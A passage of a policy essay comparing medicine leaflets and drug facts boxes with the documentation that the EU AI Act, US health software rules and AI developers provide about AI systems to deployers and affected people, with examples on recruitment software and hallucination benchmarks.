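The contrast is less impressive than it looks because the standard leaflet did not contain the answer, so its readers had to guess, while the other participants were given the number. The participants were also younger and better educated than the general population. The experiment does show that readers of the standard leaflet don't notice that the information is missing. For high blood sugar, 84 percent of them gave too high a figure, and their median answer was 10 cases when the correct answer was 3.

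Readers of the alternatives had trouble understanding the information on depression, which was less common among people taking the drug. Mühlbauer and colleagues suspect that the term "side effect" confused people because it implies that the drug causes the problem. They also warn against using such findings for hidden advertising that presents the drug as protection against depression.

Professionals make the same mistake. In *Understanding adverse drug reactions in package leaflets*, Mühlbauer and Mühlhauser (2015) surveyed 379 doctors, nurses and others in health care, and more than 80 percent wrongly thought the listed frequencies showed how often the drug caused each side effect. A doctor may therefore confirm a patient's misreading of an alarming number in the leaflet. The side-effects table in the Eliquis SmPC would not help the doctor, because it has no column for the comparison drug.

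### The drug facts box

The drug facts box is a one-page table of a drug's benefits and harms, with one column for people who took the drug and one for people who did not. Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, two doctors at Dartmouth College, developed it from the FDA's own reviews of trial data. *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) gives the example of Abilify, an antipsychotic that doctors can add to an antidepressant. In six-week trials comparing Abilify with a placebo, an extra 11 percent of patients on Abilify improved substantially and an extra 21 percent developed severe restlessness. The Medication Guide had neither figure, and even the professional label gave no numbers for the benefit in depression.

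The FDA doubted that consumers could understand such a table, so Schwartz, Woloshin and their colleague Gilbert Welch tested it. In 2009 they published two randomised trials:

- In a national sample of 231 people, everyone saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs, one of which was objectively better. With drug facts boxes added, 68 percent chose the better drug. With the standard advertisements, only 31 percent did.
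- The other trial concerned drugs that prevent heart attacks. According to Dartmouth Medicine, the college's medical magazine, 72 percent of the group with boxes correctly identified how much a drug called Concor reduced the risk, compared with 9 percent of the control group. In the control group, 65 percent overestimated the benefit by a factor of ten or more.

The trials compared the boxes with advertisements, which seldom include figures for the benefit, so they do not show that a box would work better than a good Medication Guide. They do show that most people can use numbers to make a better choice, which had been disputed. In an earlier study of 203 people, 97 percent could read percentages from the table correctly. When 274 people used a harder, nine-row table for the breast cancer drug tamoxifen, they answered four out of five questions correctly on average.

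Besides numbers, readers sometimes need to know why a fact matters. In a later trial with 2,944 people, some also read a short explanation of why it matters whether a drug prevents heart attacks or merely lowers cholesterol. Of those who read the explanation, 71 percent chose the drug that prevented heart attacks, compared with 59 percent of those who didn't.

This is the best evidence that a patient document can be plain without being vague. The leaflet for Eliquis (apixaban) could replace some of its general statements with two rows of numbers. Of every 1,000 people with atrial fibrillation who took each drug for a year, about 13 on apixaban and 16 on warfarin had a stroke or a clot elsewhere in the body, and about 21 on apixaban and 31 on warfarin had a major bleed. A patient wondering whether to go back to warfarin would learn more from these four numbers than from the leaflet's current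 list of places in the body where bleeding can occur.

Schwartz and Woloshin also wanted a separate box for doctors, with results from all the main trials and the names of the scales used to measure them. The patient's box would draw on the longest and largest trial that measured outcomes patients care about. Both boxes would take their figures from the same FDA reviews, so a reviewer could check one against the other number by number. However, someone would have to keep the figures up to date.

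An FDA advisory committee and Congress both asked the agency to consider the boxes. In 2013 the FDA wanted another three to five years to study the evidence. Mühlbauer and colleagues report that it later saw no need for new rules because one standard format for numbers "would not broadly improve health care decision making". Schwartz and Woloshin had a financial interest in the idea, as founders and shareholders of a company called Informulary. But the FDA's answer is hard to reconcile with their results, unless it meant that people's choices in an experiment are a poor guide to their choices in a clinic.

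### A summary at the top of the leaflet

Patients in the Reagan-Udall Foundation's research asked for a one-page summary of doses, side effects and interactions. The EMA has consulted on adding something similar to the leaflet, called a key information section. According to the EMA's *Consultation on a potential Key Information Section in the Package Leaflet* (2025), the section would be meant to let readers quickly identify the main safety messages, balanced with information on the medicine's benefits and risks. The idea came from a European Commission report.

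The consultation ran from 11 April to 31 May 2025 and drew 561 answers. Alexios Skarlatos, the EMA's head of labelling, reported 413 in favour, including 56 who wanted the section only for some medicines, 133 against and 15 with no opinion. Support depended heavily on who was answering:

| Group | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Patients, consumers and health professionals | 282 | 36 |
| Industry | 63 | 90 |
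| Academia | 24 | None listed |
| Other | 44 | 7 |

The respondents chose to take part, so the totals are not an estimate of public opinion. Companies would have to write the section and defend their choice of what to include, which gives them a reason to oppose it. But people outside industry shared the most common worry. Of all respondents, 78 percent feared that people would read the key information and skip the rest, while 40 percent thought the section could make the leaflet longer. Some commented that reading only a summary is better than reading nothing, which is a strong point because so many people throw the leaflet away.

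Opponents also complained of a lack of evidence, and they were largely right. Yang and colleagues describe a comparison with 80 people in which a headline section at the start of a leaflet did not help them find or understand information, although they liked it. In a later test with 20 people, 90 percent used the section at the start, but they used it in only 39 percent of the searches for which it was relevant. Neither test shows whether people at home would stop reading after the headline section.

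The EMA had announced no decision by mid-2026. Its web page on the templates listed the consultation as closed, and version 10.4, which has no key information section, was still in use. Another revision seems likely whatever the EMA decides. EFPIA (2025), the European drug industry's federation, called the current revision interim and asked for another, with a shorter leaflet, once the new law on medicines was in place. Before then, the EMA could have companies test leaflets with and without the key information section, using some questions whose answers appear only in the full text. If people whose leaflets had the section did worse on those questions, that would be some evidence for the fear that they would skip the rest.

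## What deployers and users of AI systems are told today

Under the EU's AI Act, an organisation that deploys a high-risk AI system will get a document rather like the SmPC, with contents the law specifies in some detail. The act has no equivalent of the package leaflet for the people who use the system or whose cases it helps to decide. They will get short notices and sometimes a right to ask for an explanation.

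The act came into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended it to postpone the main duties for high-risk systems, because technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their supervisory authorities. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026).

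The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which the act lists by use in its Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for systems in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Annex III includes recruitment, so the 2027 date applies to the supermarket's software.

### The instructions for use

High-risk systems must come with instructions for use, addressed to the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 13*, a page in its online edition of the amended act, lists everything the instructions must contain. The last column of the table below gives invented examples for the recruitment software.

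| Point in Article 13(3) | Required information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The provider's identity and contact details | Whom head office should call |
| (b)(i) | Intended purpose | Ranking applications for store jobs |
| (b)(ii) | Tested and expected accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and anything that may affect them | How often the ranking is wrong, and for what kinds of CV |
| (b)(iii) | Known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk | Managers rejecting everyone below a certain rank unread |
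| (b)(iv) | Where applicable, the system's ability to help explain its output | A list of the factors that lowered a rank |
| (b)(v) | When appropriate, performance for specific groups of people | Error rates for applicants over 50 |
| (b)(vi) | When appropriate, details of the input data or of the training and test data | The countries and years the past applications came from |
| (b)(vii) | Where applicable, help with interpreting the output | A low rank may only mean that the other applicants were strong |
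| (c) | Changes the provider had already planned at its first conformity assessment | Retraining every spring |
| (d) | Human oversight measures | Which applications the manager should read in full |
| (e) | Hardware, expected lifetime, maintenance and updates | How often to install a new version |
| (f) | Where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret logs | How to retrieve last month's rankings |

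This list covers most of what head office would want to know before signing. Under point (c), deployers learn in advance that the software will change, and roughly how. The SmPC has no real counterpart to this.

The phrase "when appropriate" weakens the point about groups of people. A provider could decide that figures for people with gaps in their employment were not appropriate, or never think to measure them. But a provider that knew about the fault would have to disclose it under (b)(iii), which has no such qualification.

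The instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", and comprehensible to deployers. If the deployer is a supermarket chain with lawyers and IT staff, instructions that meet this standard could still be useless to a store manager. The article doesn't require the provider to test the instructions on anyone. It also doesn't set headings or standard sentences, so two providers can comply with documents that are hard to compare. For most stand-alone systems, the provider assesses its own compliance, and no authority approves the instructions before the system goes on sale.

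The deployer's own duties depend on the instructions. Under *Article 26*, from the same edition of the act, the deployer must use the system according to the instructions and monitor it on that basis. If it has reason to think that following them may create a risk, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and stop using the system. It must also use the information from Article 13 in any data protection impact assessment it has to write, so the assessment can go out of date when the instructions change.

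The store manager is told much less. The chain must assign human oversight of the system to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but Article 26 does not require it to show them the instructions or write them a summary. The general duty to train staff does not make up for this. The act originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Since July 2026 they have had to take measures to support this understanding, but not to guarantee any particular level of it.

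### A public copy of the instructions

People affected by an AI system may be able to read the instructions written for its deployers. Providers must register stand-alone high-risk systems in an EU database, and *Annex VIII* of the act, as the European Commission reproduces it, requires them to submit electronic instructions for use. *Article 71* makes most of the database public and requires the Commission to keep it easy to navigate and machine-readable.

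Annex VIII also requires providers to keep their entries up to date. This is useful because Article 13 requires instructions to be correct but doesn't mention revising them. A provider that corrected the copy it sends to customers but not the one in the database would be in breach, and anyone could notice by comparing the two.

There are two large gaps, however. Providers do not submit instructions for systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, where people often have the most to lose from a mistake. The reader also has to know which product to look up. A public authority that deploys a system must add its own entry with a link to the provider's, but a private company such as the supermarket has no such duty. An applicant who hears only that "an AI system" ranked the applications can't find the right entry among hundreds of others. The chain could solve this at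 almost no cost by putting the product's name and a link in its notice to applicants.

Even then, an applicant using the database would be reading a text written for someone else, much like a patient who reads the SmPC online instead of a leaflet from the box.

### When the system contains another company's model

Many AI systems are built on another company's general-purpose model, such as a large language model. If the recruitment software is, its provider can only pass on what the model's maker has disclosed. *Article 53* of the act therefore requires model makers to give firms that build on their models enough information to understand the models' "capabilities and limitations" and to meet their own legal obligations. Makers must keep this information up to date but may protect their trade secrets.

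The minimum contents, listed in *Annex XII*, fall well short of that aim. They include the model's intended tasks, release date, licence, architecture, number of parameters and input formats, and information on the training data, but not accuracy, error rates or known limitations. The general duty in Article 53 still applies, so a maker must do more than fill in the annex. But a regulator can easily check whether the licence is missing, whereas it would have to argue about whether a firm had a "good understanding" of the model's weaknesses.

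Makers of free, open-source models do not have to provide this documentation unless the model is powerful enough to be classed as a systemic risk under the act. A firm that builds on an exempt model has to test it itself or rely on whatever the model's developers chose to publish.

### The Model Documentation Form

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) is a voluntary code that shows how model makers can meet these duties. Nuria Oliver and Rishi Bommasani led the work on its transparency chapter, which includes the *Model Documentation Form*, a single form with tick-box columns for three recipients: the EU's AI Office, national authorities and firms that build on the model. The maker gives those firms their items without waiting for a request, but gives the authorities theirs only when the AI Office asks and explains why.

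Some rows show how the form divides the information:

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Firms building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Type and origin of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | At least two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Amount of training data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | No |
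| Computation used for training | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| How the maker obtained and selected the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Methods for dealing with bias in the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hardware and software needed to use the model | No | No | Yes |

The form is the closest thing in the AI Act's system to a pair of documents with a common source. Its example of an exact model size is 73 billion parameters. In the version for other firms, the maker of that model would tick the box for 50 to 100 billion. The second entry is less precise, but the two are next to each other on one form, so anyone filling it in can see whether they agree.

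The form has no column for end users or affected persons, and no row for limitations. The provider of the recruitment software has an obvious use for information about how the model's maker dealt with bias in the training data, but it would have to ask for it. Companies that sign the code promise to supply additional information that such a firm needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, normally within 14 days and subject to trade-secret protection. This helps a firm that already suspects a problem and knows what to ask.

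The code is better on maintenance. The form has a date and version number at the top. Signatories must revise the documentation when relevant facts change, keep old versions until ten years after the model went on the market, and protect the text from unintended alterations. An investigator in 2030 could therefore find out what a firm knew about a model in 2026, whereas most patients could not do the same with an old Medication Guide.

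A firm that modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of the modified version. The code limits the firm's documentation to the modification, to keep the burden proportionate. That is fair to a small firm, but anyone who wants information about the whole model has to read both companies' documents and check that they refer to the same version of the original.

### Notices to workers and affected persons

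Article 26(7) requires employers to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. This would apply if the supermarket also used the software to decide on promotions. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people, including job applicants, if a stand-alone high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

In both cases the deployer only has to tell people that they are subject to the system. Telling applicants "We use an AI system to help assess applications" would be enough. Paragraph 11 also has no deadline, so a company might argue that it could wait to disclose this until the rejection letter.

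In the act's preamble, *Recital 93 Notification and information of persons by the deployer* (reproduced on ai-act-law.eu) recommends that the notice also describe the system's purpose and the type of decisions it makes, and that the deployer tell people about their right to an explanation. A supermarket that followed this advice would tell applicants that software ranks applications for store jobs, that managers use the ranking to choose whom to interview, and that rejected applicants can ask what part it played. But a recital can only help a court interpret an article and can't create a duty on its own. Even this better notice would also contain nothing about employment gaps.

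Other notices come under Article 50, which covers certain uses of AI whether or not the act classes them as high-risk. Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces the amended article, which has four main duties:

- Providers of chatbots and other systems that interact directly with people must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
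- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that other software can detect it.
- Deployers of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation must tell the people exposed to it that the system is operating.
- Deployers must disclose deepfakes, and also AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

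These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule, so the whole article is now in force. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

The notices that people see must be clear and arrive by the first interaction or exposure, which is better timing than under Article 26, but they contain little information. The European Commission's guidance page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, explains that a notice about emotion recognition need not include the system's purpose. A shopper could be told that a camera was reading faces but not whether it was measuring satisfaction or looking for bored customers to send an offer to.

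The Commission expects the notice about chatbots to help people adjust how far they trust what they read. It may help a little, but it identifies only the kind of product, like a box of tablets labelled just "medicine". A person who knows they are talking to an AI system still doesn't know whether it is wrong once in a hundred answers or once in five.

The chatbot rule has one advantage over the others: it requires the provider to build the notice into the product, so the notice reaches users even if the deployer is careless. The recruitment software doesn't interact with applicants, so they depend on the deployer to inform them.

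### The right to an explanation

*Article 86* of the act also lets some affected people ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies only if the decision rests on the output of a stand-alone high-risk system, has legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and, in that person's view, harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt, and other EU or national laws can restrict the right.

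The right to an explanation under Article 86 does not cover AI systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product. A patient whose doctor relied on an AI-enabled medical device therefore has no such right, although the patient would get a leaflet with any prescribed tablets.

BEUC, the European consumer organisation, campaigned for the right to explanation. Its paper *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) argues that explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. This is the correct test, but the wording of the article may not guarantee that explanations meet it. Suppose the supermarket tells a rejected applicant that the software ranked her 180th out of 200 and that the manager read only the top 50 applications. This describes the software's role and the main elements of the decision fairly well, but it gives her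 no reason to suspect that the software ranked her 100 places lower because she spent three years at home with a child.

The supermarket may not know that either. As the deployer, it has to give the explanation, but it can usually explain only as much as the provider's instructions for use and software allow. Patients get a leaflet before they take the first tablet, but an applicant has to ask for an explanation after the decision, and most people won't do that unless they already think something went wrong.

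The timing is also odd, because on paper applicants could ask for explanations from 2 August 2026, sixteen months before the provider has to supply the instructions that would help the supermarket answer. That start date comes from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, a copy from before the amendments, but the amending law did not postpone the article.

A deployer has a decent argument for refusing to explain a decision. The EU has postponed some of the AI Act's rules, including those that classify a system as high-risk. If a high-risk system went on the market before its new deadline, the act also exempts the companies that sell and use it, unless its design later changes significantly. The EU's data protection law already gives people a right to meaningful information about fully automated decisions, but that right may not apply when a manager makes the final choice from a ranked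 list.

According to the amending law's preamble, the exemption covers a whole type and model, so a provider that lawfully sells one copy of the recruitment software before December 2027 can go on selling the same design in 2029 without writing instructions that meet Article 13. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but there is no such deadline for systems intended for private employers.

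This may discourage providers from fixing faults. Correcting the fault with employment gaps could count as a significant change and trigger the full set of duties, which a provider would avoid by leaving the fault alone. The EU could have prevented this by exempting safety corrections, or by requiring instructions for every system still on sale after a certain date.

### Whether the documents have to agree

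The table shows what each group receives and when the duty starts.

| Recipient | Article | What they receive | Required content | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer of a high-risk system | 13 | Instructions for use from the provider | A detailed list | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Firm building on a general-purpose model | 53, Annex XII | Documentation from the model's maker | A shorter list and a general duty to explain limitations | 2 August 2025 |
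| Worker subject to a high-risk system | 26(7) | Notice from the employer | The fact of its use | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Person about whom a stand-alone system helps to decide | 26(11) | Notice from the deployer | The fact of its use | 2 December 2027 |
| Person talking to an AI system | 50(1) | Notice built in by the provider | The fact that it is AI | 2 August 2026 |
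| Person exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | 50(3) | Notice from the deployer | The fact that it is operating | 2 August 2026 |
| Person seeing a deepfake or certain published texts | 50(4) | Disclosure from the deployer | The fact that AI made or altered it | 2 August 2026 |
| Person harmed by certain decisions | 86 | Explanation from the deployer, on request | The system's role and the decision's main elements | 2 August 2026, with the doubts described above |

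None of these articles requires the notices or explanations to agree with the instructions for use, whereas EU medicines law requires the leaflet to agree with the SmPC. The AI Act requires deployers to follow the instructions when they use the system, but not when they describe it to people.

The act requires so little in the user notices that they can hardly diverge from the technical documents. A notice that discloses only that the software exists can't contradict a technical document, and it can't lack a required warning if the law requires none. But it also leaves the store manager and the applicant no better informed.

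The problem is more serious for the explanations under Article 86, and for anything longer that a deployer writes voluntarily. The provider's instructions might warn that rankings are unreliable for people with employment gaps, while the supermarket's careers page promises that the software judges everyone by the same objective criteria. Data protection or consumer law might apply to the worst cases, but no authority is responsible for comparing the two texts, and the provider may never see the careers page.

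### Clinical software in the United States

American rules on documenting AI in health care also focus on professionals. In December 2023, the federal office that certifies electronic health record software finalized a rule called HTI-1. Since the start of 2025, the rule has required developers who supply a predictive tool (such as one that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis) with their certified software to let users see 31 plain-language facts about the tool, called source attributes.

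The attributes include who developed the tool and who paid for it, which patients it is for, when not to use it, its known risks and limitations, and how representative its training data were. Others cover test results, fairness and the schedule for checking that the tool still works. Software can show some attributes as unavailable, including the results of outside validation. A doctor who sees that nobody has tested a sepsis tool at another hospital has a reason to be careful with it.

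HTI-1 is closer than Article 13 to the professional label because clinicians can open the information in the software they already use. But it has no version for patients.

In December 2025 the same office proposed removing the source attributes in another rule, HTI-5, as part of broad cuts to its certification requirements. The argument for removal is that the attributes are expensive to prepare and maintain, and have little value if busy clinicians don't open them. Many clinicians may well not open them, but the hospital staff who choose and monitor the tools are a more likely audience. Large hospitals could demand the same facts in their contracts, but a small clinic has little bargaining power over a software company.

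The FDA, which regulates medical devices as well as drugs, has come closer to separate documents for professionals and patients. In January 2025, it issued draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, recommending that the labelling explain how the device uses AI, what data was used to develop it, how well it performs and where it is likely to fail. The draft included an example model card for this purpose. For devices that patients or carers will use, it also recommended material written for them, covering the device's purpose, risks and limitations.

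Neither draft nor final FDA guidance of this kind binds companies, but a company that ignores it can expect questions when it applies for approval. The guidance is most useful to patients who operate a device themselves, such as a heart monitor at home. A patient whose hospital scan goes through AI software will probably never see the software's labelling.

### What AI developers publish

Outside these rules, developers decide what to publish. In the largest count of model cards, from 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed about 32,000 of them on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Developers had filled in the section on training most often, and seldom the sections on limitations and evaluation, which a deployer needs most. Many of these models were small projects by individuals, so the result is weak evidence about what big companies publish.

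The big companies' system cards, by contrast, are long. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, has about 120 pages. It is useful to researchers, journalists and rival laboratories, but few customers will read it to the end. Companies also publish short model summaries and help pages, and put a line of text near the box where the user types. These are easier to read, but no outside body checks them against the system card.

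OpenAI's April 2025 system card for its o3 model shows how much detail can fail to reach users. On PersonQA, a test that tries to provoke false answers with questions about people, o3 gave false information on 33 percent of the questions, compared with 16 percent for o1, an earlier model. The card attributes this to o3 making more claims overall, which leads to more correct claims as well as more false ones. An ordinary ChatGPT user saw the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

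The notice was true of both models, and the test was harder than everyday use. But a user who moved from o1 to o3 could not learn from the notice that the newer model was more likely to invent facts about a person. A warning this general stays true however the product changes. A help page with the two percentages and a sentence on what they mean would have been more useful, but someone would have had to revise it for each new model.

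Developers also leave things out of the long documents on purpose. METR, an independent evaluator, examined internal data on how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and published its conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The reason is respectable, and METR had at least seen the evidence. But a deployer explaining the findings to its staff would have to repeat METR's conclusion without being able to check it, whereas a doctor who doubts the warning about stopping Eliquis can look up the number of strokes in section 14 of the label.

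## Where the comparison between a drug and an AI system holds and fails

Several groups have proposed modeling labels for AI systems on drug labels. The main proposals come from health care, where drug labels are already familiar, and most involve a single document.

### Proposals modelled on the drug label

*Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes how the idea arose at Duke University. Engineers and clinicians had built a model that estimated, at admission, a patient's risk of dying during the hospital stay. They meant to use it to start planning palliative care earlier. In one meeting, someone asked whether it could also help choose patients for intensive care.

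The harmless-sounding question reminded the team of an earlier model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, which was accurate only because hospitals gave them intensive care. Using the model to choose patients for lighter treatment would have endangered those with asthma.

The team's answer was the Model Facts label, a single page for the clinicians who see a model's output. It gives the model's name, version and location, what it predicts and how, how well it performed, how to use it, and when not to. The sample label is for a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It warns against using the model after a patient's first episode of sepsis, using it in intensive care without further evaluation, and letting it assign treatment automatically.

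Sendak and colleagues want each hospital that adopts a model to have its own label, with results from local patients. A committee like those that oversee hospital medicines would approve both the model and the label, and clinicians could look up what changed between versions. The team had not yet tested the layout and asked others to criticise it.

The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's later template, *'Model Facts' v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*, adds fields for the 31 facts that the US rule on health record software requires. This is convenient for software companies, but the label began as a short list of information clinicians can act on, and it now also has to satisfy a regulator.

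*Using labels to limit AI misuse in health* (Nsoesie and Ghassemi, 2024) proposes a label that follows the drug label more closely. Eva (2024), in a blog post with the same title, lists its eight sections: approved usage, unapproved usage, potential side effects, adverse reactions, warnings and precautions, use in specific populations, completed studies, and the algorithm's ingredients. A company could easily list a model's training data as ingredients, but it might struggle to decide which faults are side effects and which are adverse reactions.

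In an MIT News *3 Questions* interview, Marzyeh Ghassemi says a label should state when, where and how the model is meant to be used. A hospital should know, for example, whether the training data covers the Covid-19 pandemic, when medical practice was very different.

Both of these proposals are for a single document. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) and Harvard's Division of Clinical Informatics (DCI) come closer to the prescriber label and patient leaflet that medicines have. Their policy brief, *Ensuring Responsible AI Integration in Healthcare*, suggests that "separate labels may be needed for providers and patients", where "providers" means doctors and hospitals. The labels would avoid formulas and jargon, and readers could ask for more information. The brief does not explain how the two labels would differ or who would keep them consistent. AMIA and DCI also ask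 policymakers to limit paperwork and duplicate data entry, which a second label would increase unless both labels drew on the same facts.

### What patients want to know

Most AI labels treat the clinician as the end user, as *Building Trust* (2026) points out. The University of Michigan team behind that study asked the public what a label for patients should contain. In 2024 it held five online meetings, each lasting five and a half hours, with a total of 159 Michigan residents. They received a booklet about AI in health care, heard presentations and designed labels in small groups. In a survey afterwards, each participant had 21 points to divide among ten kinds of information. These five received the most:

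| What participants wanted to know | Points |
|---|---|
| How the tool protects their privacy | 500 |
| Whether it works for all patients, regardless of gender, race, ethnicity, age or disability | 439 |
| Whether it meets industry standards for safety and effectiveness | 432 |
| How their care team uses it | 422 |
| Whether it improves health | 410 |

If everyone used all their points, an even split would have given each item about 334, so privacy was a clear but not overwhelming favourite. The team deliberately recruited more people from communities often left out of health research, so the participants were not a representative sample.

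Safety might have ranked higher if participants had known more about how hospitals adopt AI. Many assumed somebody would thoroughly evaluate a tool before anyone used it on patients, so they saw less need to put safety information on the label. The researchers note that current policy does not always justify this assumption. A user document that followed the vote too closely could leave out the warnings patients most need.

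In another experiment, reported in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (Zhu, 2026), 340 American patients saw mock labels for a smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation. Information about regulatory approval, high accuracy, a doctor's oversight and the benefit over usual care each raised the likelihood of trusting the device by between 14 and 19 percent. Privacy information had less influence, but every label included it, and the labels differed only in whether patients had to opt in to data sharing or opt out. The Michigan participants were voting on which information to include at all, so the two results are compatible. Trust is also an odd goal for a label, since disclosing a serious weakness should reduce it.

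A hospital choosing an AI tool to detect cancer would want to know how many cancers the tool misses, what data it needs, whether it works on the hospital's scanners and how staff can tell when its performance is getting worse. TIERRA's *AI Tool Label*, a web page from the Michigan team, shows a finished label for an invented tool that detects cancerous lesions. The label gives a telephone number and discloses that patients can't opt out. Its entry under health improvement is only "Reduces errors in diagnosis", with no figure, and it has no section on when the tool fails. A hospital could not choose a tool from this label, and a patient might conclude that the tool has no weaknesses.

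A drug's manufacturer can write nearly everything in the leaflet. For an AI tool, however, only the hospital knows five of the ten items on the Michigan list: how its staff use the tool, whether patients can opt out, how patients will find out about it, whom they should call and who is responsible for its quality. A provider could not write a complete user document from the deployer document alone, so the provider and the hospital would both have to keep it up to date.

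### A model changes more often than a drug

Apixaban tablets made in 2031 will contain the same active substance as those on sale today, whereas AI models can change every few weeks. Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models. A deployer can also change how a system behaves without changing the model, by rewriting its standing instructions or connecting it to another database.

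An update can improve a model overall while making it worse at something important. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' general index but 14 points lower on one test of coding agents, because it was more likely to omit key facts from its answers. A deployer that assumed the new version was better at everything would have left its documentation out of date.

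Drug documents change too, because researchers keep learning more about the drug. But because a drug's composition is fixed, everyone knows which product the document describes. A deployer can get much the same certainty by keeping one version of the model and its instructions until somebody has tested the next, and the Model Facts label has a place for the version. Keeping one version is practical for a sepsis model on a hospital's own computers, but harder when the model runs on its maker's servers, because the maker may withdraw the old version before the deployer is ready.

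A software provider can put the user document inside the product and update both together, whereas a drug company can't replace the leaflet in a sealed box. But someone still has to write the new text in time, and a provider that releases a model every two weeks is unlikely to interview 20 readers about each version.

### A general-purpose model has no closed list of uses

A drug label lists the approved uses and gives doses and trial results for them. The maker of a general-purpose model can't do the same, because people ask one model to write a wedding speech, summarise a contract and explain a baby's rash, and nobody can test every request in advance.

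But in practice, a drug isn't limited to its listed uses either. Doctors often prescribe drugs for purposes not on the label, and every Medication Guide includes a reminder of this for patients. The label is still useful because it shows which uses have evidence behind them.

Ghassemi proposes something similar for flexible models in the interview with MIT News. A developer might test a model that turns doctors' notes into billing codes and find that it overbills for certain conditions. The label would list billing as an approved use and disclose the bias. A hospital that wanted to use the same model to decide which patients should see a specialist would then know that the evidence did not cover that use.

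The problem is also smaller if the document describes the finished system instead of the model inside it. Recruitment software that contains a general-purpose model still has one main job, and its provider can test how well it does that job.

A public chatbot is still a general-purpose tool when it reaches the user. A doctor who prescribes a drug for an unlisted use has at least decided that the likely benefit is worth the risk. Nobody makes that decision for a parent who asks a chatbot about a rash. Omitting some uses is therefore tolerable in a document for doctors but a serious gap in one for the public.

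### Error rates depend on the test, the version and the settings

In a drug trial, researchers count the outcomes in a particular group of people on a particular dose. AI error rates are less standardised, and readers can easily misunderstand them even when they are accurate.

Artificial Analysis's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on factual questions about subjects such as law, health and business. It defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and refusals. The rate therefore shows how often a model guesses when it lacks the correct answer.

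Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gave a rate of 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, the firm reported 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, although it was a stronger model overall than GPT-6 Astra. Someone who read "50 percent" in a leaflet would probably conclude that half of the model's answers were false. The table converts three of these rates into responses per 100 questions, using the firm's overall scores, which subtract wrong answers from correct ones.

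| Model and effort setting | Hallucination rate | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% | 48 | about 2 | about 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% | 58 | about 5 | about 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% | about 65 | about 17 | about 17 |

Claude Opus 5.5 gave the most correct answers and the most wrong ones. A researcher who checks every answer might well prefer it, but someone who asks once and acts on the reply would be safer with either of the Gemini models. If a user document gave only the number of correct answers or only the number of wrong ones, people could choose the wrong product.

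The effort setting controls how much work a model does before it answers, and more effort doesn't always help. On a test of reasoning about long professional documents, Artificial Analysis found that Gemini 4 Neon scored 33.4 percent at high effort but 28.0 percent at the next level up. The figure in a deployer document would therefore apply only to the setting the provider tested, and would stop applying if an employee chose a different one from a menu.

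Results can also vary when the settings stay the same. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. On a single try, the best five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly. They averaged 85.8 percent when a question counted as correct only if the model got it right every time, across repeated attempts and close variants. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers.

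Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so models probably fail less often in everyday use. The gap between the two scores still matters for anyone who writes a user document, because someone who relies on a system daily needs to know how consistently it gets things right, and the usual accuracy figure doesn't show this.

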